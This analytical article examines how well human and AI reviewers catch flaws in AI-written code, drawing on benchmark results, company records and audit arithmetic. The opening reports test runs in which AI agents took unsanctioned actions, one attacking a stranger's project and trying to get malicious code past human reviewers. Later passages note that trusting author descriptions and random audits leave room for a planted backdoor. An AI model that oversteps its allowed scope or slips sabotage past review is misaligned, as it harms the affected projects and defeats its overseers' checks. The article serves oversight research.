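The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These numbers don't give a rate of sabotage, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and many did not involve submitting code for review.

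The conditions were also unusual. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute can't yet say when the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people, and it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

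The agent also attacked a stranger's project because it thought this would help it complete its assigned hacking task, whereas a coding agent that secretly planted a flaw in its employer's software would be working against its task. The incident is evidence that a model can try to get malicious code past a reviewer without being told to, but it isn't evidence that coding agents sabotage the work people give them.

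The people who caught the code had a reason to be suspicious because it came from an unfamiliar account. A company's reviewers would have much less reason to doubt the company's own coding agent if it had submitted hundreds of sound changes before a sabotaged one.

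## Can AI reviewers find what people miss?

When OpenAI gave the same flawed code to people and AI reviewers, the AI reviewers found substantially more of the flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code from ChatGPT. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to point out errors.

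The contractors who inserted the bugs described each one in writing. Raters could then check whether a review mentioned the bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the review. The researchers also asked for bugs that an AI reviewer missed at least once in three tries, which should have put the AI reviewers at a disadvantage.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers add that some people could surely have beaten the models. The models also flagged trivial issues and nonexistent bugs much more often than people did.

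This experiment used short code and models that are now old, but it tested people and AI reviewers on the same flaws, which newer benchmarks don't do.

Other tests of early AI reviewers were less encouraging. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and mostly commented on minor matters such as style and typos. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 recommended about 2.4 times as many improvements to 240 changes as human reviewers had, but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised. Some of ChatGPT's other suggestions may have been useful, so the low overlap doesn't show which reviewer was better.

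### 265 vulnerabilities that had already been merged

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on real vulnerabilities from nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 code changes. Nearly all introduced a vulnerability that was discovered later, and seven were failed attempts to fix one.

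To confirm that a change had introduced the flaw, the researchers usually ran the same attack on three versions of the program. The attack had to fail on the version before the change, succeed on the version after it, and fail again once they added the later repair. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed automated checks, and people judged the other 48.

Each AI reviewer received the diff, the author's description and the project's code, with instructions to look for security flaws. It had no access to the web or to the project's history. A review counted as a catch only if it explained the cause of the flaw.

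| Model | Flaws found | Detection rate | Average cost per change | Average minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
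| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The top four AI reviewers are too close together to rank. All eight were faster than a person would be. The median change in SecPRBench added or removed 173 lines, which would take a person about 83 minutes at Fagan's preparation pace.

Claude Opus 5.5 also judged which reviews counted as catches, including its own. This seems to have made little difference. When the researchers compared its verdicts with those of an older model, Sonnet 4.6, only seven of Opus 5.5's own 265 results changed, four in its favour and three against.

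There were 23 flaws that none of the eight models found. Thirteen of these were logic errors, in which the program follows the wrong rule. On average, the models found 51.5% of all logic errors but 73.1% of mistakes in handling memory.

Like human reviewers in the Chromium OS data, the AI reviewers struggled with flaws that depended on several parts of a program. They found 69.6% of flaws when the cause was in one file, but 38.5% when it involved five or more. For example, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs other programs in isolation, altered how one function numbered its tables of data. Code outside the diff still used the old numbering, so the program could write to the wrong table. A reviewer had to open that code to see the mismatch.

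### The right file and the wrong explanation

In 68% of the misses, the AI reviewer commented on a file containing the flaw but described a different problem. One nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left the program using memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported almost the opposite mistake, that the program was failing to release the memory.

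If the researchers had counted any comment on the right file as a catch, the average detection rate would have risen from 63% to about 88%. But that standard would also have counted 75% of the reviews of the repaired changes as catches, even though the flaw was gone. A comment in the right place is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer understood the flaw.

A wrong explanation might still help if it makes a developer look closely at the code and notice the real problem. It could also lead them to fix something harmless, or to dismiss the comment once they see the explanation is wrong. SecPRBench didn't test how developers would respond.

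The researchers also tried two tools designed for security review, with opposite results. OpenAI's Codex Security reduced GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. A tool from Anthropic raised Opus 5.5's rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished reviewing.

Anthropic's tool achieved this partly by raising the average number of comments per change from 2.5 to 8.4, and the median cost rose about tenfold. The tool found six flaws that all eight models had missed, but each was in a report with at least 14 comments, so a developer would have had to pick out the important one.

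### Bugs found before and after the merge

CRBugBench covers bugs in general, including security flaws. Yang and colleagues, a different team from SecPRBench's, built it from the 98 open-source projects mentioned earlier. Human reviewers caught 500 of its 1,000 bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other 500 afterwards. The AI reviewers were not told that each change contained a bug.

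The best AI reviewer tested, Claude Opus 5 running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. Each review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered later. When limited to its top comment, it found 48.3% and 36.2%, so a developer who reads only that comment would miss many of the bugs Opus 5 found.

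The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from two private codebases at one large company. These codebases averaged more than 100,000 files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but that difference explained just a fifth of the drop. The models may also do better on public projects because they saw some of that code in training. A company therefore can't assume an AI reviewer will do as well on its own code as on a public benchmark.

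The six strongest models read the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Models spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of steps.

AI reviewers sometimes trusted the code's author too much. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the author explained what a condition was supposed to do in both the description and a code comment. The code did something else, and every model accepted it. A saboteur could exploit this trust by writing a convincing description, though AI reviewers caught most of the planted flaws in *CyberDual*.

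### Why neither benchmark gives a human detection rate

Every flaw in SecPRBench had already been merged, so anyone who reviewed those changes must have missed the flaw or let it through. The benchmark leaves out all the vulnerabilities that human reviewers stopped, so its results don't show that AI reviewers beat people by 78% to zero.

Suppose a person catches 60 of 100 flaws, and the 40 they missed go into a benchmark. The person scores zero on that benchmark, while an AI reviewer that finds 30 of the 40 scores 75%. But if the AI reviewer finds only 20 of the 60 flaws the person caught, its total is 50 out of 100, and the person is the better reviewer.

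The original reviewers also may not have been looking for security flaws, whereas the SecPRBench models were told to. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, a similar instruction tripled the share of people who found a flaw.

CRBugBench includes bugs that human reviewers caught, but its human detection rate is 50% only because the researchers chose 500 bugs of each kind. They report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%, and this number depends on the same choice. People caught 500 of the bugs, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the remaining 500:

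$$\frac{500 + 0.642 \times 500}{1000} = 82.1\%$$

If human reviewers had caught only 200 of the 1,000 bugs, the same calculation would give about 71%.

SecPRBench is still good evidence that AI reviewers can find vulnerabilities that people missed. The four best models each found about three-quarters of the flaws in it. They might do worse on flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which neither benchmark can include.

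### Can a model find flaws in its own code?

If the same model writes and reviews a change, it might repeat its mistake. Blain and Noiseux tested this with 89 programs in which their solver had proven a flaw. They returned each program to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs (79%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o did worst, recognising 12 of its 18 programs, while Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own.

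Standard scanners had missed most of these flaws, so the reviews added something that a scanner didn't.

But every program in the test was flawed, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. The programs were also short, and the models were older and mostly weaker than those in SecPRBench. The 79% is probably too optimistic for a model reviewing its own changes to a large project.

### Do people review better with AI help?

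Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, partly because they deleted some of its comments. This suggests that people and AI reviewers can correct each other's mistakes.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, got a less favourable result when they looked at serious problems. The researchers inserted problems ranging from duplicated code to logic errors into small Java and Python programs, then asked 29 developers to review the programs. The developers completed 72 reviews, a third of them without help and a third with a review from ChatGPT.

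With ChatGPT's help, developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find a larger number of serious ones or save time. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments in their own reviews. They also commented on a narrower range of places than developers without help, concentrating on those ChatGPT had pointed to.

For the remaining third of the reviews, the researchers wrote comments that identified every problem they had inserted, and told the developers that an AI had written them. Developers still took as long as those working without help, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A more accurate AI reviewer may therefore not save much time if people check its work properly.

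The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could have missed a modest improvement in finding serious problems. The version of ChatGPT it used was also a much weaker reviewer than current models. The tendency to focus on the code the AI flags may matter more with newer models, which developers have more reason to trust.

AI help looked more useful in an experiment on writing unit tests. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) gave students an hour to expose defects in a Java library. The 30 students who used AI tools found 6.5 defects on average, compared with 3.7 for 48 students who had done the task without AI in an earlier study.

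| Average per student | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |

False alarms nearly doubled, but the number of tests more than doubled. In both groups, roughly one test in ten raised a false alarm.

The students without AI had taken part more than a decade earlier, in a study published in 2012. The groups may have differed in training or motivation, so AI may not account for the whole improvement. The students also couldn't see the library's source code, so the experiment measured testing rather than code review.

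Even so, asking an AI for tests may be a good way to use it during review. If a reviewer of the class-times function never thought of two touching classes, an AI's list of tests might include that example, though the reviewer would still have to check the AI's expected answer.

Evidence from working teams is mixed. In the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), most developers thought an AI reviewer improved their code, but changes took longer to close on average. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing problems the AI reviewer found. Some worried that it missed critical issues a person would have caught.

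### How many of the comments are worth reading?

A useful comment can get lost among trivial ones. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 changes from coding agents that only AI reviewers had commented on and that the projects had closed without merging. For 59 of them (60.2%), at most 30% of the comments were about a substantial problem such as a crash, a security flaw or slow performance.

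The researchers identified substantial comments mainly by searching for keywords, which may have made the AI reviewers look worse than they were. A keyword search could miss a question like "What happens if a customer types -3?", which points to the vulnerability in the shop's code without using a word like "crash" or "security".

They conclude that noisy comments contributed to projects abandoning the changes. But they didn't measure how noisy the comments on merged changes were, and those may have been just as noisy. People may also have ignored some of the abandoned changes because they weren't interested in them, leaving only the AI reviewers to comment.

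Developers seem to act on comments from AI reviewers less often than on comments from people. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a larger analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments and 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool.

Newer models can still leave people with many comments to check. In SecPRBench, Opus 5.5 averaged 2.2 comments on each repaired change, which would mean 220 comments a day for a team with 100 changes a day. The benchmark doesn't give a false alarm rate, because the researchers had confirmed only that one particular flaw was gone from each change, and some comments might describe other real flaws.

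### How many flaws get past both reviewers?

A person and an AI reviewer together can catch more than either one alone, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose that the AI reviewer misses 30% of flaws and the person misses 60%. If their misses are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss a flaw because the AI missed it, the share that both miss is the product of the two rates:

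$$0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18 = 18\%$$

Out of 100 flaws, the AI reviewer misses 30. The person catches 40% of those 30, or 12, which leaves 18.

If instead the person misses every flaw that the AI reviewer misses, all 30 escape. The AI reviewer has already caught all 40 flaws that the person catches, so adding the person doesn't raise the detection rate.

CRBugBench gives a rough idea of where the truth lies. If misses were independent, Opus 5 would miss the same share of bugs whether or not people had caught them. In fact, it missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those discovered after the merge. If these rates hold and people miss 60% of bugs, Opus 5 would miss about 30% overall, and the share that both miss would be:

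$$0.6 \times 0.358 \approx 21\%$$

| Relationship between the misses | Flaws that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 18 |
| Same overlap as in CRBugBench | 21 |
| The person misses everything the AI misses | 30 |

This estimate is uncertain. The researchers had to trace the later bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and any mistakes in doing so would make Opus 5 appear to miss more of those bugs than it did. The overlap may also differ for security flaws.

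The flaws that two AI reviewers miss can overlap much more. In SecPRBench, GPT-5.6 sol missed 117 of the 265 flaws and GPT-6 sol missed 63. They missed 59 of the same flaws, compared with about 28 if their misses had been independent. Adding GPT-5.6 sol's review to GPT-6 sol's would have caught only four more flaws.

Using models from different companies helped more, but less than it would have if their misses were independent. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 all missed the same 27 flaws, when independent misses would have left three or four. All eight models missed the same 23, when independent misses would have left about 0.05. Some flaws may be hard for every model, or the models may share weaknesses from similar training data. The grading may also have been too strict in some cases.

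The way a team combines its reviewers can create overlap too. The human reviewers in CRBugBench probably read most of the changes without comments from a strong AI reviewer. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people who had an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned. If a person checks only the AI reviewer's comments, every flaw the AI misses will get through, however skilled the person is. Reading the change before opening the AI's comments might prevent this, but Tufano and colleagues didn't test that order.

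## How much AI-written code does anyone read before it is approved?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged changes per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months, when about 90% of its changes carried its label for AI-written work.

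The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

### Who reviewed the extra changes?

AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. People also commented on fewer changes, down from 39% at the start to 21% at the end. The rest of their reviews were approvals without a comment.

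The percentages understate the shift because the company was producing so many more changes. If the starting rates applied in early 2025, then for every 100 changes the company handled at that time:

| What a person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Left no recorded review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number with no recorded human review grew ninefold.

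Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which helped clear the queue because those changes no longer had to wait for a person. At one point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took about 66 hours or more from first edit to merge, and that time fell in early 2026. But among changes on which a person commented, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. The company sped up because a smaller share of its changes went through careful human review, not because people reviewed faster.

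AI-written code doesn't seem to have received less review than comparable code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

This was one company with unlimited AI tools and a public target, which He and colleagues regard as an unusually favourable setting for raising output. Other companies may therefore have kept more of their human review.

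### Do steady merge and revert rates mean that quality held up?

The company's merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The change is weak evidence about quality because reviewers decide what to merge, and they had changed how they reviewed.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are flawed, and that reviewers reject 60% of the flawed ones and merge the rest. They merge 94 changes, four of them flawed. If the number of flawed changes later rises to 20 and reviewers reject only 30% of them, they still merge 94 changes, but 14 of those are flawed, more than three times as many as before.

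Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are better evidence because they happen after the merge. Their share of all changes declined slightly. But someone has to notice a flaw before reverting the change, and much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers repaired AI-written changes more often. Within a week of merging one, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes may only mean these developers were busier. The records don't link each fix to the change it repaired. He and colleagues conclude that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden problems.

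*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested merged code more directly by rerunning 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, three fell short of the claimed improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers chose changes that came with new or edited tests, so these rates may not apply to agent-written changes in general. But the results do show that a project can merge a change that doesn't work as described.

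### Why do studies of public projects disagree?

Studies of public GitHub projects differ widely on whether people review agent-written changes less than human-written ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a small gap. Averaged across projects, 34.5% of merged agent-written changes had no human review, compared with 30.5% of human-written ones. The gap was very large in *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) and almost absent in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a modest gap in open-source projects at AI organisations.

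Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as human review:

| Study | What counts as human review | Agent or AI changes without it | Other changes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Any person taking part, including the author | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Duma and colleagues | A written comment from a person | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | A comment or review from someone other than the person who opened the change | 79.0% | 19.8% |
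| Bodkin and colleagues | A formal review by someone other than the author | about 28% | about 20% |

The large gap in the third row depends on whose account opened the change. The 79.0% figure is for changes that people opened from their own accounts after working with an AI. Gao and colleagues counted such a change as having no outside feedback if the only commenter was the person who had prompted the AI. When an agent's own account opened the change, that person's comment counted, and only 1.3% of those changes closed without any human comment or review. The two groups probably differ in other ways, such as which tools people used, so the counting rule may not explain the whole difference.

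The best-known figure from Duma and colleagues is that AI reviewers alone handled 57.6% of the agent-written changes that received a review. The same projects also used AI reviewers on human-written changes, where the figure was 52.9%. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agent-written changes and 30.8% of all human-written ones, so they don't seem to have neglected agents' work in particular.

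The result also depends on how researchers average their data. For their 34.5% figure, Agarwal and colleagues weighted a project with five agent-written changes the same as one with five thousand, and they averaged over the whole study period. When they pooled all the changes by month, the share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the rate for human-written changes stayed at about 14%. A study that ended in 2025 would have missed part of this decline.

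Projects also seem to have skipped review more readily for some kinds of change than for others. Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agent-written changes to tests went without human review, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes. Tests provide little reassurance if they repeat the agent's misunderstanding, so leaving them unreviewed can be risky even though customers never run them.

Bodkin and colleagues excluded 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Among the remaining contributors, people formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that it came mainly from people who submitted many AI-written changes, not from the typical contributor.

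Review coverage for the 42 heavy submitters was about 50% in early 2024, before agents were common. It later fell below 30%, or to about 40% when the researchers followed the same set of active projects throughout. These accounts were chosen for how much they submitted, not for their AI use, so their low coverage doesn't directly measure how people treat AI-written code. But because these few accounts are so active, it can still leave a large amount of code unreviewed.

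AI use is also hard to detect. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of it in 17% of changes by the end of their study, a figure they treat as a minimum. Some changes in the group with no sign of AI use were probably AI-written too, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Can records show whether anyone read the code?

A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing to correct may leave no comment, so Duma and colleagues warn that some changes they count as unreviewed may have been silently approved. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 68% of changes had a human review in April 2026, but only 21% would count as reviewed if a written comment were required.

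The same problem affects a result from Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*. They inspected 364 merged agent-written changes by hand, after removing those that only bots had reviewed. In 288 of them (79.1%), they saw no reviewer edit the code directly or give feedback that led to a revision. Reviewers may still have read those 288 changes, since a correct change may need no revision.

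The share also depended heavily on the agent. OpenAI's Codex wrote 167 of the changes, and 165 of those showed no such involvement. Without Codex, the share falls from 79.1% to 62%. Peralta and colleagues suggest that the projects using each agent had different review practices, so the difference may have little to do with the quality of the code.

Approvals can overstate how much code is read, because a person can approve a change without reading it. The time before a merge only loosely limits how much reading took place. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the median agent-written change in May 2025 merged after about 20 minutes. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, which is faster than Fagan recommended, a reviewer could read 67 to 133 lines in that time. But the reviewer may have spent most of the 20 minutes doing something else, or the person who prompted the agent may have read the code before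 submitting it.

Even a comment is weak evidence that someone read the code. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% of those on human-written changes. Someone could write such an instruction after studying the code or after seeing only that a check had failed.

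Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-written code as they had on code in general in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%. Reviewers may have been reading less carefully, but the code may also have contained more repetitive lines that needed no comment.

### Does the person who prompted the agent count as an independent reviewer?

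Review coverage depends on who counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues show how much this matters by sorting merged changes by who took part in the review:

| People who took part | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For agent-written changes, "the author" in this table usually means the person who prompted the agent. If the agent counts as the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and agent-written changes have more independent review than human-written ones (65.5% compared with 48.0%). If the agent counts only as a tool, the person is checking their own work, and agent-written changes have much less independent review than human-written ones (25.4%).

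How well the person who prompted an agent can review its code depends on the kind of flaw. They didn't write the code, so they may notice a slip that a human author would overlook in their own work. They also had no part in any sabotage the agent commits on its own. But if they misunderstood what the software was supposed to do, they will probably accept code that follows the same misunderstanding. They also want to finish the task, and their review offers no protection if they told the agent to plant the flaw.

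A reviewer's independence matters only if they read the code carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants failed to fix most of the silent defects in code they had requested. The experiment had no outside reviewers for comparison, so it can't show how many more flaws a second person would have caught.

Working reviewers seem to want the person who prompted the AI to check the code as well. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found they were more willing to review an AI-written change when an identifiable person had tested it, could answer questions about it and would maintain it. GitHub's requirement for another approver on Copilot's changes fits this view.

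When reviewing code for sabotage by an agent, a team can reasonably count the person who prompted it as one reviewer, provided that person has read the code. The team needs someone else to catch mistakes about what the software should do.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, shows how far an agent's output can exceed what a person can read. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

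The old code had 535,496 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner supervised the agents, and the whole job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading that much code once would take:

$$\frac{535{,}496}{400} \approx 1{,}339 \text{ hours} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{535{,}496}{200} \approx 2{,}677 \text{ hours}$$

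One person working eight hours a day would need 167 to 335 working days to read all the lines. In 11 such days, they could read 3% to 7% of them, but only if they ignored Fagan's advice to stop after two hours. Finishing in 11 days would take 16 to 31 people doing nothing else.

These figures are too low, because a reviewer would have to read the new code rather than the old. The agents produced over a million lines of Rust, which would take at least 2,500 to 5,000 hours to read. At their peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, roughly 200 to 400 times as fast as a person would read them.

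Sumner relied on other checks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, each set of edits went through two adversarial reviews, in which the reviewer looks for faults. At that speed, AI must have done these reviews. The first complete version didn't compile into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Rust's compiler is a useful check because it catches many common mistakes in handling memory, although programmers can switch off some of its protections for parts of the code.

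The project also had Bun's existing tests, and the new version passed 99.8% of them on 9 May, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. That article describes the job as 960,000 lines in six days, perhaps because it counts the new code and describes an earlier stage. Sumner warned at the time that he might throw all the code away. By 19 July, Anthropic appeared to be using the Rust version in its coding tool Claude Code, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who found the names of 563 Rust files inside it (Willison (2026)).

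These checks work unusually well for a translation because the old program shows how the new one should behave. An agent building a new feature has no old program to match. Even in a translation, if the old code lacked a security check, a faithful version would lack it too and could still pass every test.

### What do AI companies say about reading their own code?

Several people at AI companies say that they or their colleagues now read little of the code their models write. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

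Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, published a list of steps for companies adopting AI. He put Anthropic on step 3, where the code is protected by automatic reviews and by limits on what agents receive, and people get involved only in exceptional cases. He said the company was pushing toward step 4, where Claude itself starts most of the agents. In a report that Bodkin and colleagues also quote, Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This implies that people there still review at least some of it.

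These statements are informative because the speakers know the work firsthand, but they aren't measurements. One researcher's habits may differ from those of the team that maintains a product. Bodkin and colleagues also chose the quotations to support their argument that AI companies should have outside auditors test whether staff understand the work they approve.

The official figures don't answer the question either. Google's statement that its engineers approve its AI-written code doesn't show how much of it they read. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. This means that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved it, all of which the person can do without reading the code.

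According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people step in to correct an agent, but a person may step in because a test failed, without looking at the code that caused it to fail.

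## What do these results imply for approving code at scale?

A team can estimate how many flaws get past its reviewers from four numbers: how many changes it handles, what share of them are flawed, what share a person reviews, and what share of the flaws in reviewed changes people find. If each flawed change has exactly one flaw:

$$\text{escaped flaws} = \text{changes} \times \text{flaw rate} \times (1 - \text{coverage} \times \text{detection rate})$$

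To catch a flaw, a reviewer has to read the change and then notice the problem, so the chance that review catches a given flaw is coverage times the detection rate.

Suppose a team handles 1,000 changes a month, and 5% of them are flawed. People review 70% of the changes and find 40% of the flaws in those.

$$1000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.7 \times 0.4) = 36$$

Coding agents then triple the number of changes, while review capacity grows by half, from 700 changes a month to 1,050, so coverage falls to 35% of changes.

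$$3000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.35 \times 0.4) = 129$$

Reviewers now catch 21 flaws a month instead of 14, but more than three times as many escape as before. Raising only the share of changes reviewed, or only the share of flaws that reviewers catch, wouldn't help much. If people reviewed every change but still found only 40% of the flaws, 90 would escape each month, and if they caught every flaw in the changes they reviewed but still reviewed only 35% of changes, 98 would escape.

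The 5% flaw rate is invented, and the 40% detection rate is a round number from the wide range that the experiments found. At the company that He and colleagues studied, coverage fell much less than in this example because each reviewer took on more changes. That doesn't necessarily mean that fewer flaws escaped. The team in the example could keep its coverage at 70% by reading twice as fast, but if that halved the detection rate to 20%, the same 129 flaws would escape, and measuring coverage alone would not reveal the problem.

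### What does an AI reviewer add?

Suppose that an AI reviewer reads all 3,000 changes and finds 70% of the flaws, which is close to what the best models managed on public projects. If people's misses are independent of the AI reviewer's:

$$150 \times 0.3 \times (1 - 0.35 \times 0.4) \approx 39$$

| Who reviews | Escaped flaws |
|---|---|
| People only, at 35% coverage | 129 |
| AI reviewer only | 45 |
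| Both, with independent misses | 39 |
| Both, with the overlap seen in CRBugBench | 40 |
| Both, if people miss everything the AI misses | 45 |

The AI reviewer brings the total almost back to the original 36, mainly because it reads every change. Human reviewers stop at most six more flaws. The overlap makes little difference here because people never open two-thirds of the changes. If people reviewed all of them, the range would widen to between 27 and 45.

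A detection rate of 70% may be too optimistic, especially for private code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined findings of several AI reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors, according to an automated matcher. At that rate, 56 to 65 flaws would escape in the example. The calculation also assumes that someone fixes every flaw the AI reviewer reports, even when the review contains many other comments.

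### What can a random sample certify?

A team that can't read everything could have auditors carefully read a random sample of merged changes. Let $f$ be the share of merged changes that are still flawed, $d$ the auditors' detection rate and $n$ the number of changes they read. Each audited change has a probability $fd$ of producing a finding, so the probability that the whole audit finds nothing is:

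$$(1 - fd)^n \approx e^{-nfd}$$

This drops to 5% when $nfd$ is about 3. If the auditors find nothing, the team can therefore set a 95% upper bound on the flaw rate:

$$f \lesssim \frac{3}{n \times d}$$

With 3,000 audited changes and a detection rate of 40%, the bound is 3 / 1,200, or 0.25%. Omitting the detection rate would wrongly give 0.1%.

At Fagan's preparation pace, reading 3,000 changes of the median size in CRBugBench for such an audit would take about 4,500 hours. Discovering that flawed changes are being merged takes much less time. In the earlier example without an AI reviewer, 129 of the 3,000 merged changes (4.3%) are flawed, and auditing about 175 of the 3,000 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw.

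The bound is useful for ordinary accidental flaws because their total harm depends on how many there are. It is of little use against a single planted flaw. Suppose one of 30,000 merged changes contains a backdoor. A random sample of 3,000 has a 10% chance of including it, and the auditors then have a 40% chance of noticing it, so the audit would miss it 96% of the time. The 0.25% bound would still be true, since one change in 30,000 is about 0.003%.

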